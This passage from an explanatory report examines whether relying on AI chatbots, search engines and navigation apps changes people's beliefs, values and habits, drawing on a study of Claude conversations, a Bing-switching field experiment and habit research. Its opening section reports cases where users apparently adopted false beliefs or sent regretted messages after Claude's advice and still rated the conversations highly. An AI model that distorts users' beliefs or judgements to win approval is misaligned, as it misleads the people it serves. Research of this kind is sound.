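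The row for value judgements matters most here. It counts conversations in which people delegated moral judgements, which needn't have changed their values. A woman who asks whether her partner's behaviour is manipulative may have a settled view that manipulation is wrong, and want to know whether this is a case of it. If Claude wrongly says that it is, she will have a false belief about her partner. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of character can be classed as either value judgements or factual beliefs.

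They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had been distorted. Unlike the December sample, the rated conversations included some apparent distortion of value judgements. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

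Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over that year. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had come to rely on Claude more, had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or were different people from those who had left ratings before.

The logs are especially poor evidence of lasting changes in values. The analysis treated each conversation separately, with no record of what the user valued a month earlier or later, and no comparison with similar people who hadn't asked Claude. The main sign of distorted actions or value judgements was regret, as when users sent a message Claude had drafted and later said "it wasn't me". But someone who regrets a message because it doesn't sound like her is still judging it by her own standard, so her regret isn't evidence that her values changed. A user whose values had changed would feel no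 regret, and this method would miss her. Finding no distorted value judgements in December is therefore weak evidence that values stayed the same.

### The case for taking the advice

Defenders of AI advice can point out that people without a chatbot seldom think carefully and independently. They ask a friend or open the first search result, and in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching online made people more likely to believe false news. If AI answers are right more often than these other sources, someone who defers to AI will hold more accurate beliefs and get more of what she already wants. Deferring would then empower her by Sharma and colleagues' own definition.

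This is a good argument if the answers are more accurate, but the field studies of Google and the Washington Post did not test whether people were better informed afterwards. The evidence on personal advice is less encouraging. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found discernible long-term benefits for psychosocial health or well-being. In one of them, by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed the advice they got.

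Another defence is that people have a right to delegate decisions. Patients let doctors choose their treatment, and some adults willingly live under the authority of a religious order. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be harmless, and suggest that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They worry more about deference without informed consent or adequate safeguards. A doctor has professional duties and must respect the patient's wishes, but a user who asks a chatbot to judge her marriage may have little idea what standards it applies.

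Even so, she may reasonably choose to get the chatbot's opinion rather than spend another month undecided. Her right to do that gives others a reason not to stop her. But she would have the same right whether or not the advice changed what she wants, so having it doesn't show whether the advice will.

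## Why people stay with one search engine

People who rely on search results or AI answers usually use the same search engine from one day to the next, and many of them never chose it. Browsers come with a default search engine, which handles searches typed into the address bar unless the user changes the setting. Google has about 90 per cent of the world market and spends about $26 billion a year to be the default, according to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). Google says that people use it because it is good and that they could easily switch.

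Economists call a search engine an experience good, meaning that people can judge its quality only by using it. A Google user sees Google's answer to her question but not the one that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would have given. She may stay with Google because it is better, or because she thinks Bing is worse than it is. She may also stay because changing the setting is a nuisance, or because she never thinks about switching. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment to separate these explanations, paying Google users to try Bing.

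### A model of staying and switching

In their model, the utility that a person expects from using a search engine for two weeks is

u = η × p + q + χ

Here p is any payment she gets for using the search engine, and η converts dollars into utility. Its quality as she perceives it is q, which covers the relevance of its results, its advertisements and everything else about it. Her personal taste for that search engine is χ, which differs from person to person but, by assumption, never changes.

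People know the quality of their default search engine but may be wrong about the other one until they have used it for two weeks. Outside the experiment nobody gets paid, so a user who thinks about the choice leaves her default only if

(difference in q) + (difference in χ) > σ × (1 − δ)

where both differences are the alternative minus the default. The switching cost σ is the one-off nuisance of changing the setting, and δ is the weight she gives to the next two weeks relative to these two. Multiplying by 1 − δ spreads the one-off cost over the whole time she will benefit from the change.

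The model has separate parameters for inattention. A fraction φ of users never consider which search engine to use, however much they might gain from switching. Each of the others considers it with probability π in any two-week period.

Suppose a Google user thinks Bing's quality is worth $3.00 less to her than Google's every two weeks, but she has a personal liking for Bing worth $2.90. She prefers Google by 10 cents. If she tries Bing and finds the quality gap is only $2.79, she will prefer Bing by 11 cents, and will switch if she is paying attention and switching takes little effort.

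### The experiment

In March and April 2024, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 Americans through Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants. All of them used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge browser on a desktop or laptop, and installed an extension that recorded their searches for the next two months. The researchers dropped people who rarely searched, had no consistent search engine or left early, leaving a final sample of 1,461. About 96 per cent used Google.

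The researchers assigned the Google users to groups at random.

| Group (number of Google users) | What the researchers did | What the group helps to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control (52) | Explained how to change bookmarks | Behaviour without any intervention |
| Active Choice (149) | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and guided them through the settings | Switching cost, by comparison with Control |
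| Switch Bonus (1,059) | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then gave them the same active choice | Strength of preference, while the payment lasted; effect of experience, by comparison with Active Choice afterwards |
| Default Change (136) | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | Inattention, by comparison with Switch Bonus at the end |

*Pre-Analysis Plan* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) set out the instructions before the experiment began. The researchers told the Active Choice group that "whether you change it or not is up to you," so that nobody would switch just to please them. They told the Switch Bonus group in advance that a reminder of how to change the default would come after 14 days, so that nobody would refuse the money for fear of being stuck with Bing. The Default Change group got no such reminder.

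### Choosing before and after trying Bing

When Google users had to choose a search engine, only 1.2 per cent switched to Bing. That is about two people out of 149, too few for a precise estimate, but it rules out the idea that many Google users want to leave and just haven't bothered to change the setting. The estimated switching cost is correspondingly low, at 0.4 cents per two weeks, or about 60 cents over six years with the same computer.

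Paying people to try Bing had a much larger effect. Of the Google users offered $10, 58 per cent switched for the two weeks. When the payments ended and these people had to choose, 33 per cent of them kept Bing.

People who disliked Bing most presumably refused the money, so a fair comparison with the 1.2 per cent in the Active Choice group has to include everyone who received the offer, not just the people who accepted, of whom 33 per cent kept Bing. Even if nobody who refused ever used Bing, about 19 per cent of those offered $10 (0.58 × 0.33) tried it and then chose to keep it. The gap was similar in the recorded searches. In the last week of the experiment, Bing's share was 22 per cent across the Switch Bonus group, including those who had refused, and 2.5 per cent in the Active Choice group. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, selection can't explain a gap that large.

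However, the groups differed in more than their experience of Bing. When choosing, the Switch Bonus group could keep Bing by changing nothing, whereas the Active Choice group had to give up Google. People may favour whatever they already have, even when someone makes them choose. Some of the Switch Bonus group may also have felt grateful for the money or taken the offer as a recommendation.

The study's few Bing users provide a check on these explanations. The researchers offered about half of them $10 to use Google for two weeks. Afterwards, Google's share was 16 per cent in this group, compared with 18 per cent among Bing users who only had to choose a search engine. If people tended to keep whatever they had just been using, or whatever someone had paid them to use, Google's share should have been clearly higher in the group offered money. Allcott and colleagues conclude that Bing users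 already knew how good Google was. But with only 32 people in one group and 33 in the other, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points.

### How a few cents can change so many choices

Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would have wanted $3.20 to use it instead of Google for two weeks, according to the model. After two weeks of using Bing, the figure was $2.99. The 21-cent difference is the model's estimate of the effect of learning, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 58 cents.

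This small change had a large effect on choices because many people were nearly indifferent. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 per cent during the two weeks. Others had much stronger preferences, and an offer of $25 raised Bing's share only to 74 per cent. In the fitted model, making Bing 21 cents more attractive raises the share of Chrome users who would choose it from about 3 to 18 per cent, though the median user still prefers Google by almost three dollars.

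Whatever happened to the people who stayed with Bing, it need not have been dramatic. An improvement of 21 cents over two weeks is one and a half cents a day. If it was a change of taste rather than belief, it was a slight one for the typical user. (The model assumes that everyone's view of Bing improves by the same amount, so it could miss a few people who came to love it.)

The 21-cent estimate also depends on who took part. Prolific's participants answer surveys for money, and may care more than most people about a dollar or two. They were also younger and more educated than American adults overall. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to match American computer users by age, income and education, the estimate rose to 74 cents.

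### Did they learn about Bing or get used to it?

Allcott and colleagues call the effect of experience "learning", and they have some evidence for it. Google users who accepted $10 rated the two search engines before and after using Bing, on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Their average rating of overall quality rose from −1.43 to about −0.90, so they still thought Google was better on average, but by less. In an exit survey of people who had actively chosen to keep Bing, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected.

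However, 57 per cent said they had got used to it. People could give more than one reason, and at least 23 per cent must have given both, since the two figures add up to 123 per cent. Only 5 per cent said they had always wanted to use Bing.

Someone "accustomed" to Bing might have learned where to find the weather or the maps, formed a new habit, or grown fond of the way Bing looks, which would be a change of taste. The model assumes that taste stays constant, so it can't distinguish any of these from learning about Bing's quality. Suppose the Google user in the earlier example never revised her opinion of Bing's quality, but her personal liking for it grew from $2.90 to $3.11. She would then prefer Bing by 11 cents, as before, and the model would count the 21-cent increase as learning.

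Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the first answer in the exit survey means people learned about Bing, while the second means they got more utility from it once they were used to it. Both raise perceived quality in their model. The distinction hardly matters for predicting market shares, but it is the main question here because only the second could involve a new basic preference.

The ratings also don't show why people stayed with Bing. They rose for its result pages, advertisements, AI chat, rewards and privacy. People can hardly learn how a company handles their data from two weeks of searching, so part of the increase may reflect a generally warmer feeling towards Bing. People who later went back to Google had clicked on Bing's results just as often in the early days as those who stayed, and neither group clicked more as time went on. So those who stayed don't seem to have found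 more useful links than the others, or to have become better at finding them.

In an appendix, Allcott and colleagues replace learning with habit formation in their model, assuming that people are never wrong about Bing but dislike using any search engine they aren't used to. In one version, people who have used a search engine stay used to it permanently. In the other, they lose their familiarity with Google while they use Bing. Both versions can reproduce the difference between the Active Choice and Switch Bonus groups that Allcott and colleagues attribute to learning in the original model.

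The learning model predicts that correcting everyone's beliefs about quality, without giving them any experience, would lower Google's share by about 9 percentage points. The habit-formation model predicts no change, because it has no false beliefs to correct. A version of the information test for drivers would be to show a random group convincing evidence of how good Bing's results are without having them use it. The experiment didn't include such a group.

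The study did include Bing users who tried Google, and their results are evidence against the simplest account of taste, that people come to like whatever they use. But they had probably all used Google before. If familiarity lasts, as in the first version of the habit model, two more weeks of using Google would not have made them any more familiar with it.

### Turning Bing's results upside down

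If people stayed with Bing because they learned that its results were good, they should have been less likely to stay when the results were bad. To test this, the researchers used the extension to reverse the order of the unpaid results on every Bing page for about half of the Google users in the $10 group. They didn't tell these users about the change.

When Bing's results were reversed, the share of searches on which people clicked the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points. Their overall rating of Bing still improved over the two weeks, but by 0.37 less than it did among people who saw the normal order. They rated the relevance of Bing's links slightly lower than they had before trying it, which suggests that Google users had expected Bing's normal results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones. This is good evidence that many of them started with a false belief about Bing.

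Yet the reversal had little visible effect on whether they stayed. Among people who had accepted the $10, it lowered Bing's later share by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. The estimate is compatible with a fall of about 9 points, and also with no fall at all. (In their plan, Allcott and colleagues had intended to include people who refused the offer, who never saw the reversed results. They moved that version of the analysis to an appendix.)

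This makes it less likely that people stayed mainly because Bing's links were more relevant than they had expected. They may have cared more about other features, such as the layout or the AI chat, or they may just have got used to Bing. Most searches may also be so easy that the order of the results hardly matters. Someone who types the name of her bank, for example, will recognise the right link even if it is halfway down the page.

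People noticed that the search engine was worse and many kept it anyway, so a search engine could apparently let its results deteriorate without losing many users. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling against Google in which the court said that Google's own experiments suggested it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

### The people who forgot to switch back

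The Default Change group had the least contact with the researchers. Of the Google users in it, 81 per cent accepted $10 to use Bing for two days. After that, nobody paid them, reminded them or asked them to choose. Among those who switched, Bing's share fell from 100 per cent to 66 per cent after a week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months.

Almost half of them kept using Bing after the two days. In the exit survey, only 38 per cent of those still using it said they wanted to, while another 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. Someone who saw only their searches might therefore overestimate how many had come to prefer Bing.

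The model's estimate of inattention comes mostly from comparing this group with the Switch Bonus group. Across the whole Default Change group, including people who had refused the offer, Bing's share settled at about 40 per cent. Among Chrome users, 77 per cent had switched at the start. The Switch Bonus results suggest that only about 21 per cent of Chrome users want Bing once they have tried it. If a fraction φ never reconsiders and everyone else ends up with what she wants, then

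0.40 = φ × 0.77 + (1 − φ) × 0.21

This gives a φ, the share of users who are permanently inattentive, of about 0.34, which matches the published estimate of 34 per cent. It also means that roughly half of those still using Bing at the end would have chosen Google if asked.

"Inattentive" may be too strong a word for some of them. A person who remembers every morning that she meant to change the setting, but puts it off, is paying attention. She counts as inattentive in the model because the estimated switching costs, at less than a cent, are too small to explain her behaviour. The distinction makes little difference to the question of preferences, because she uses Bing and still prefers Google whether she forgot or procrastinated.

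Allcott and colleagues reject the idea that people ignore the choice of search engine because it isn't worth their attention. If that were so, people who strongly preferred Google would have switched back from Bing. Many Google users had such a preference, yet Bing kept a much larger share in the Default Change group than in the Switch Bonus group.

Inattention is normally easy to miss because most inattentive Chrome users have Google as their default and would choose it anyway. They behave like people who have compared the two search engines and chosen Google.

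### Choice screens and defaults

After the European Commission ruled against Google in 2018, Google introduced a choice screen in Europe that asks people setting up a new Android device to pick a search engine. The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo studied its effects and those of similar screens in Russia and Turkey. According to Hovenkamp's *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (2024), they found that Google's market share fell by between less than 2 per cent and as much as 12 per cent, depending on the country and the choice screen. A ProMarket article by the researchers who ran the Bing experiment puts the loss in the EU at under 2 percentage points.

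The EU result is close to what one would expect from the Bing experiment, even though one concerns phones and the other desktop computers. A choice screen makes people think about the decision but doesn't show them what the alternatives are like. It might have more effect in a country where many people have already used a rival. That could explain some of the larger falls, since Russia has a big domestic search engine, Yandex.

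Few people leave Google when asked, but Google still pays a lot to be the default. Hovenkamp notes that it paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2021. Without those payments, some other search engine might buy the position, and Google would lose the users who never switch back and those who find that they like the new one.

Hovenkamp's own model suggests another reason. Because search engines learn from clicks, every user whom a default keeps in place makes the default search engine a little better for everyone else. In his model, a default increases its owner's market share by

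σ / (2 × (t − η))

where σ is again the switching cost, t measures how strongly people's tastes divide them between search engines, and η now measures how much quality improves with the number of users. If t is 1 and σ is 0.1, a default adds 5 percentage points when η is zero and 25 when η is 0.8. In that case people who stayed with the default would be responding to a real difference in quality, although the default had helped to create it.

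This feedback seems weak in practice. Using Bing's own records, Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise the click rate on its top result from 23.5 to only 24.8 per cent. They describe this part of their work as more speculative than the rest.

They also used the model to simulate several policies for American desktop users. The table's last column gives the change in consumer surplus, a dollar estimate of how much better off people are, judged by their own preferences.

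| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| Everyone has correct beliefs about quality | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| Both | 75.8% | $5.92 |
| Choice screen on Chrome only | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |

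Making everyone choose a search engine would slightly increase Google's share, because more people would switch away from Bing on Edge than from Google on Chrome. Almost all of the $5.47 gain would go to Edge users who prefer Google but have never changed their default.

Making Bing the default everywhere would reduce Google's share the most but also do the most harm. About a third of Chrome users would never switch back, including some who strongly prefer Google. The size of that loss is uncertain because nobody in the experiment received an offer above $25. The simulation assumes that anyone who refused $25 would have accepted slightly more. If the limit were $50 instead, the loss would be about $110.

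All these gains and losses depend on the assumption that each user's taste stays the same. Under that assumption, letting people try Bing for two weeks before they choose produces a gain of 6 cents a year. If people instead lose their familiarity with Google while they use Bing, as in the second version of the habit model, the same policy leads to the same market shares but costs the average user $2.30 a year. Some people who had been happy with Google would choose Bing after the two weeks only because Google had become unfamiliar.

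## Habit: when following becomes automatic

When Allcott and colleagues replaced learning with habit in their model of search engines, "habit" meant being used to a search engine and liking it better for that reason. Psychologists usually mean something narrower, a response that a familiar setting triggers once someone has repeated it there often enough. (The people who never changed their search engine back from Bing may have had no habit in this sense, since keeping a default takes no action at all.)

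### Testing for a habit

How often a driver uses her navigation app doesn't show whether she uses it out of habit, because someone who carefully compares routes every morning might also choose the app every time. The standard laboratory test for habit is to make a behaviour's outcome less valuable and see whether the behaviour continues.

*Investigating habits*, a review of the methods, describes an early experiment in which Adams trained animals to press a lever for a reward, then made them stop wanting the reward by pairing it with a drug that caused nausea. When they returned to the lever, pressing it produced nothing, so they couldn't learn anything new from the results. Animals with only moderate training pressed less than before, which meant they had been pressing for the reward. In many experiments since, rats with much more training have kept pressing for a reward they no longer want,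 and psychologists call that a habit.

A gentler method is to let the animal have its fill of the reward. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour they had earned in training or a different one. Mice with little training pressed the lever less after filling up on the earned flavour.

The same result is surprisingly hard to get with people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. Even some animals keep acting for the outcome after long training, according to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*. People may still form habits over years of driving to work, which are very different from a few sessions in a laboratory. But these findings are a reason to be careful about calling a behaviour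 automatic just because someone repeats it.

The test can also indicate a habit where there isn't one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the outcome hasn't lost enough of its value, people who are still deliberately pursuing it will seem to be acting out of habit. Suppose a driver thinks the app saves her 4 minutes. On a working day she values each minute at 1 unit, and she also values finding her own way at 1 unit. On a lazy Saturday each minute might be worth only half a unit to her. The time saved is still worth 2 units, so she follows the app, and an observer who assumed that she no longer cared about time would wrongly call this a habit. Following the app would be a mistake only if she valued a minute at less than a quarter of a unit.

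### Why a reliable app stops people comparing

In *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits*, the economist Colin Camerer and his colleague Xiaomin Li propose that a familiar setting triggers a habit once the habit's reward has become reliable. In their "neural autopilot" model, a person keeps a running estimate of an option's reward and tracks how far each new experience differs from that estimate. While the differences stay small, she repeats her usual choice without comparing it with others. Camerer adds in *A Neurally-Inspired Model of Habit and its Empirical Implications* that she goes back to comparing when the average difference passes a threshold.

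Suppose a commuter expects the app's route to take 30 minutes, and it is usually within a minute of that. After each trip she moves her estimate a quarter of the way towards the time it actually took, and updates her average surprise in the same way:

new average = 0.75 × old average + 0.25 × latest surprise

She compares routes again if the average goes above 5 minutes. One morning an accident makes the trip take 50 minutes, a surprise of 20 minutes. This raises the average from 1 minute to 5.75, so she starts comparing routes again.

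Now suppose that, instead of the accident, permanent roadworks make every trip take 40 minutes. The first surprise is 10 minutes, which raises the average only to 3.25. Her estimate also rises, to 32.5, so the next surprise is smaller. The average peaks at about 4.6 on the third day and then falls as she gets used to the longer trip. With these numbers, the single accident breaks her habit but the permanent delay never does, even though she loses far more time to the delay.

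In the model, only the size of a surprise matters, so an unusually fast trip could also make her start comparing again. A habit can therefore form around a mediocre route if its travel times are predictable. In other models, repeating an action strengthens the habit whatever the result.

The commuter has stopped checking whether the app is still the best way to get what she wants. Neither account requires her to enjoy the app or value her time less than before.

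### Hard questions first, then easy ones

The best-known experiment on habitual searching is by the psychologist Benjamin Storm and his colleagues Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin. One group answered difficult trivia questions, such as who was king of England during the American Revolution, from memory, while another had to look the answers up on the internet. Both groups then got easier questions, such as what a baby goat is called, and could search if they wanted to (UC Santa Cruz, *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are*, 2016).

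People who had used the internet for the first set of questions were more likely to use it for the second. They also turned to it sooner, and Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, the publisher's press release, says that 30 per cent of them didn't try to answer even one of the easy questions from memory. Some of them might have searched for everything anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how much the first round changed them. The comparison between the groups is better evidence that the first round had an effect.

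The researchers also made searching inconvenient. Participants had to get off a sofa and use an old, slow iPod touch, but those who had searched before were still more likely to search again. This makes it less likely that they searched only because they already had a computer in front of them.

But a single session is hardly enough to form a habit in the psychologists' sense. The people who searched had just seen that the internet could answer hard questions, and may reasonably have expected it to answer easy ones. Participants did give more correct answers when they searched. They may also have kept searching to avoid having to decide whether to stop. Storm interpreted the results more broadly, saying that people might once have tried to remember something but "now we don't bother". The experiment supports this for the few minutes after a search, but can't show what people will do a month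 later.

Similar experiments with other memory aids suggest that people generally carry on with the method they have been using, whether that is an aid or their own memory. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes one by Scarampi and Gilbert, which made some participants use reminders and others rely on memory. When both groups could choose, they tended to stay with the method they had just used. If we explain continued searching as a new taste for searching, we would also have to say that people made to rely on memory acquired a taste for remembering within the hour. It is simpler to suppose that people tend to repeat what they have just done.

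People may keep a habit even when the original reason for it has gone. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, describe a study by Patrick and colleagues in which participants copied a pattern that they could reopen on a screen. Those who had trained with a delay before the pattern opened learned to rely more on memory, and they continued to do so after the delay was removed.

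Chiappe and colleagues had 158 students listen to sets of two to ten letters and then type them out. The students could write the letters down as they heard them. Some had practised with sets of two, four and six letters, others with six, eight and ten. Those who had practised with the larger sets wrote letters down more often afterwards, and the difference was greatest for the small sets, where they needed the help least. This resembles Storm's result, although the experiment didn't involve a search engine.

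Attempts to repeat or extend the research on search engines have been less successful. Feldman (2017), in *How Further Internet Use accelerates Future Internet Use*, tried a version of Storm's experiment on high-school students and found no effect, but the paper was written for a junior science academy and is weak evidence. A much-cited 2011 study reported that difficult trivia questions made people think of the internet automatically, which slowed them down on a task involving internet-related words. Two attempts within a large replication project failed to reproduce this, and Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, didn't find conclusive evidence for it either. These failures count against the idea that people have come to think of Google whenever they don't know something, but they don't refute Storm, who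 tested a different effect.

### What commuters learned from a strike

Better evidence about real routines comes from a strike on the London Underground, which closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of 5 and 6 February 2014. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used records from Oyster cards, the smart cards passengers pay with, to find out whether commuters returned to their usual routes afterwards. They followed 18,113 people who took the Underground every working morning for four weeks, apart from the strike, and who travelled on at least one strike day.

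Of these, 6,946 had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Larcom and colleagues checked which of them made a different journey on 14 February, a week after the trains were back to normal. Some people change their journeys in any week, so the table shows how much more common switching was among commuters affected by the strike than among the rest. The researchers couldn't see where people changed trains, so they tried several ways of identifying affected commuters.

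| Commuters counted as affected | Extra share who switched (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Made a different journey during the strike | 5.4 |
| Usual first or last station closed | 2.6 |
| Journey time changed by a factor of at least 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Journey time changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Journey time changed by a factor of at least 2 | 2.8 |

Larcom and colleagues think the true figure is close to 5.4, because the other definitions miss many people who had to change their route. Someone whose connecting station closed, for example, would count as unaffected in the second row. But in the first row, a commuter who happened to start a new job on 5 February would count as affected by the strike and as having switched, even though the strike didn't cause the change. The second row avoids this problem because station closures don't depend on what the commuter chose. The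 true figure may well lie between those in the two rows.

In either case most people went back to their old journey. Those who didn't could have taken the new one at any time before the strike, and nothing stopped them from returning to the old one afterwards. By the logic of revealed preference, they had found a journey they liked better.

Their aims need not have changed. Commuters affected by the strike cut their travel time by about 1 per cent more than the others, or 20 seconds on an average trip of 32 minutes. That 20-second average includes everyone who returned to the old route. If all the savings went to the one in twenty who switched, each of them would have saved nearly seven minutes. This seems a lot, so other commuters probably saved some time too, perhaps by using the new route occasionally.

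Many people had apparently misjudged the network. The Tube map shows how stations connect but distorts the distances between them, and commuters in areas where it is more distorted were more likely to change their journey after the strike. So were commuters on slow lines, though this result was less consistent. Trains on the Circle line averaged about 23 kilometres an hour between stations, compared with 39 on the Victoria line, and a passenger who has never taken the faster line may not realise how slow her own is. These patterns are easier to explain if people had wanted a quick trip all along and were wrong about how to get one than if the strike had given them new tastes.

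Some commuters may also have learned about their own tastes. Larcom and colleagues quote a man who took a boat on the Thames because of the strike, called it "a great journey" and thought he would go back by boat too. He might always have liked travelling by river but never had a reason to find out.

New habits alone don't explain the new journeys. Two days is very little time to form a habit, and many people kept experimenting after the strike. One commuter who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf tried starting from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two starting stations for a while, and then settled on Elverson Road. She seems to have been comparing her options, perhaps for the first time in years.

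### Was it worth sticking to the old route?

On Stigler and Becker's account of routines, a commuter who thinks there may be a better route could still be right not to look for it if the search is enough trouble. Larcom and colleagues estimated that trying the best alternative for a single day would have to cost the commuter more than £380 to justify not trying it, assuming that the average saving of 40 seconds a day, for both directions combined, would last four years.

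This figure depends on how much people dislike commuting. Forty seconds a day adds up to about eleven and a half hours over four years, so £380 works out at more than £30 an hour. For someone who would pay only £10 to avoid an hour on the Tube, the figure would be a little over £100. That still seems too much for one day's inconvenience, though a commuter who doesn't know which alternative is best might need several days to find it. Larcom and colleagues are more cautious in the published abstract than in the working paper, saying only that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

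The strike is also a reason not to treat what people did before they had an app as their true preferences. The routes these commuters took unaided were partly habits that served them badly. Online journey planners already existed, and many of the commuters had probably used one, but they still hadn't switched to a better route. A driver who now follows an app may have given up a road that she took for ten years without ever comparing it with another. If she doesn't compare the app's routes with others either, she has exchanged one habit for another, though the new one may get her to work sooner.

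### Can a habit become a taste?

Habit, as described so far, doesn't involve wanting anything new. But people might come to like what they do repeatedly, and two well-known accounts describe how this could happen.

People can come to like something more just by seeing it repeatedly, an effect psychologists call mere exposure. In 1968 Robert Zajonc reported that the more often people had seen a nonsense word, an invented Chinese character or a photograph of a stranger's face, the more favourably they rated it, even though they had gained nothing from it and learned nothing useful about it. If search pages work the same way, people could grow fond of Google's layout from seeing it every day, even if another search engine gave the same results.

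The effect on drivers is less clear. Someone who has driven the river road a thousand times should have grown fond of it, which would make her less willing to follow the app. But if the app sends her a different way each week, she has little chance to get attached to any road. She might come to like the app instead, because she hears its voice and sees its blue line every day.

To test this for search, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same results in one of two page designs for a month. They would then tell everyone that the results are identical, let them practise with the unfamiliar design until they could use it equally fast, and ask them to choose between the two. If people still gave up a little money to keep the design they had been using, neither a belief about accuracy nor a lack of practice could easily explain their choice. The Bing experiment was far from this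 kind of test because the two search engines differed in almost everything. Even a clear result would show only that people like familiar pages, not that they care less about finding good sources.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed the other account in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). A person's past use builds up a stock, S, which fades over time. In a simple version, where c is what she uses in each period and δ is the share of the stock that fades,

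S (next period) = (1 − δ) × S + c

Her utility depends on both c and S. If a larger stock makes additional use more valuable to her, past use leads to further use. Becker and Murphy had drugs and cigarettes in mind, where the stock also harms the user, but the same mechanism could apply to a harmless activity.

Suppose finding her own way is worth 1 unit to a driver and using the app is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × S, where S is her stock of past app use. A fifth of that stock fades between trips, and each trip with the app adds 1. At first S is zero and the app is worth only 0.5, so she finds her own way if she considers only today. If a broken road sign forces her to use the app for four trips, S rises to about 2.95 and the app becomes worth 1.09, so she will now choose it freely. If she keeps using it, its value approaches 1.5.

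In Becker and Murphy's model, however, people look ahead. A driver who knew all this would start using the app straight away, without needing the broken sign. Compared with going alone, she would lose less than 1 unit in total over the first four trips, then gain up to 0.5 on every trip after that. In this model, becoming dependent on an app can be a good plan.

It is debatable whether her taste has changed. Becker and Murphy would say it hasn't, because her utility function stays the same and only S changes. But if S makes her enjoy being guided more, she now ranks a guided trip above an unguided one for its own sake, with the same beliefs as before. For this report's question, that is a change of taste. If S instead reflects something like how quickly she can enter an address, she values guided trips more because she is better at using the app. The mathematics is the same in both cases,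 so finding that past use raises present use wouldn't show which one is true.

It would be easier to find out whether drivers look ahead at all. If the makers of a free app announced that they would start charging in six months, drivers who behave as Becker and Murphy suppose should begin to use it less now, because building up a stock of past use is less valuable if they will soon have to pay to enjoy it. Camerer contrasts his own model with economists' usual approach, in which consuming something now makes it worth more later. Drivers on autopilot would probably carry on until they got the first bill. A driver who uses the app only because she believes it is quicker, and who can go back to her own route whenever she likes, would probably do the same.

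To show that using an app had given people a taste for being guided, researchers would need to randomly vary how much people used it. Months later, they would need to test these people on roads that everyone knew equally well, where the app saved no time. If the app had created that taste, people who had used it more should accept a slightly slower trip to have guidance, even when asked to make a fresh choice.

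Motivation is easier to measure than this, but it is not a reliable substitute. Chiappe and colleagues found that students were less motivated to report the letters correctly when they could no longer write them down. This could be the beginning of a distaste for unaided effort, but the students also did worse without their notes, and people tend to try less hard at things they expect to fail.

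## Loss of skill and the rising cost of acting unaided

A driver may also come to follow her app more because finding her own way has become harder. The psychologist Adrian Ward gave an example in a 2025 feature in Nature. He had driven around Austin, Texas, for nine years when the maps on his phone stopped working, and he couldn't find his way to a good friend's home. He presumably still wanted to see his friend, but getting there without the maps now took more time and effort and carried a greater risk of getting lost. Together, these make up the cost of acting unaided.

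Using the app can itself raise this cost. Suppose a driver enjoys finding her own way enough to accept up to 5 extra minutes for it. When she is in full practice, going alone takes between 0 and 10 minutes longer than following the app, depending on the trip, and every value in that range is equally likely. In her first year with the app she therefore uses it on half of her trips. That gives her less practice, and her skill falls. Say that if she used the app on a share a of last year's trips, the extra time on each trip grows by that same proportion. After the first year, a trip that used to take 4 extra minutes takes 6. This is over her limit, so she now uses the app for that trip too. Her share of trips with the app in the next year is

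1 − 5 / (10 × (1 + a))

The share of trips on which she uses GPS rises from 50 per cent to 67, then 70, and settles at about 71. Her tastes stay fixed, since finding her own way is worth 5 minutes to her throughout, but its shadow price rises, as Stigler and Becker describe. The share levels off here because she still makes the easiest trips without GPS and so keeps some practice. If the extra time she needs without GPS grew three times as fast, the share would settle at about 86 per cent.

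This would happen to real drivers only if using an app reduced their practice enough to weaken their skill, and weaker skill made them use the app more. What they lose also matters. Ward may have failed to learn the streets of Austin and still be as good as ever at learning a new city. A driver who had become worse at learning any new place would have a bigger problem.

### Learning less along the way

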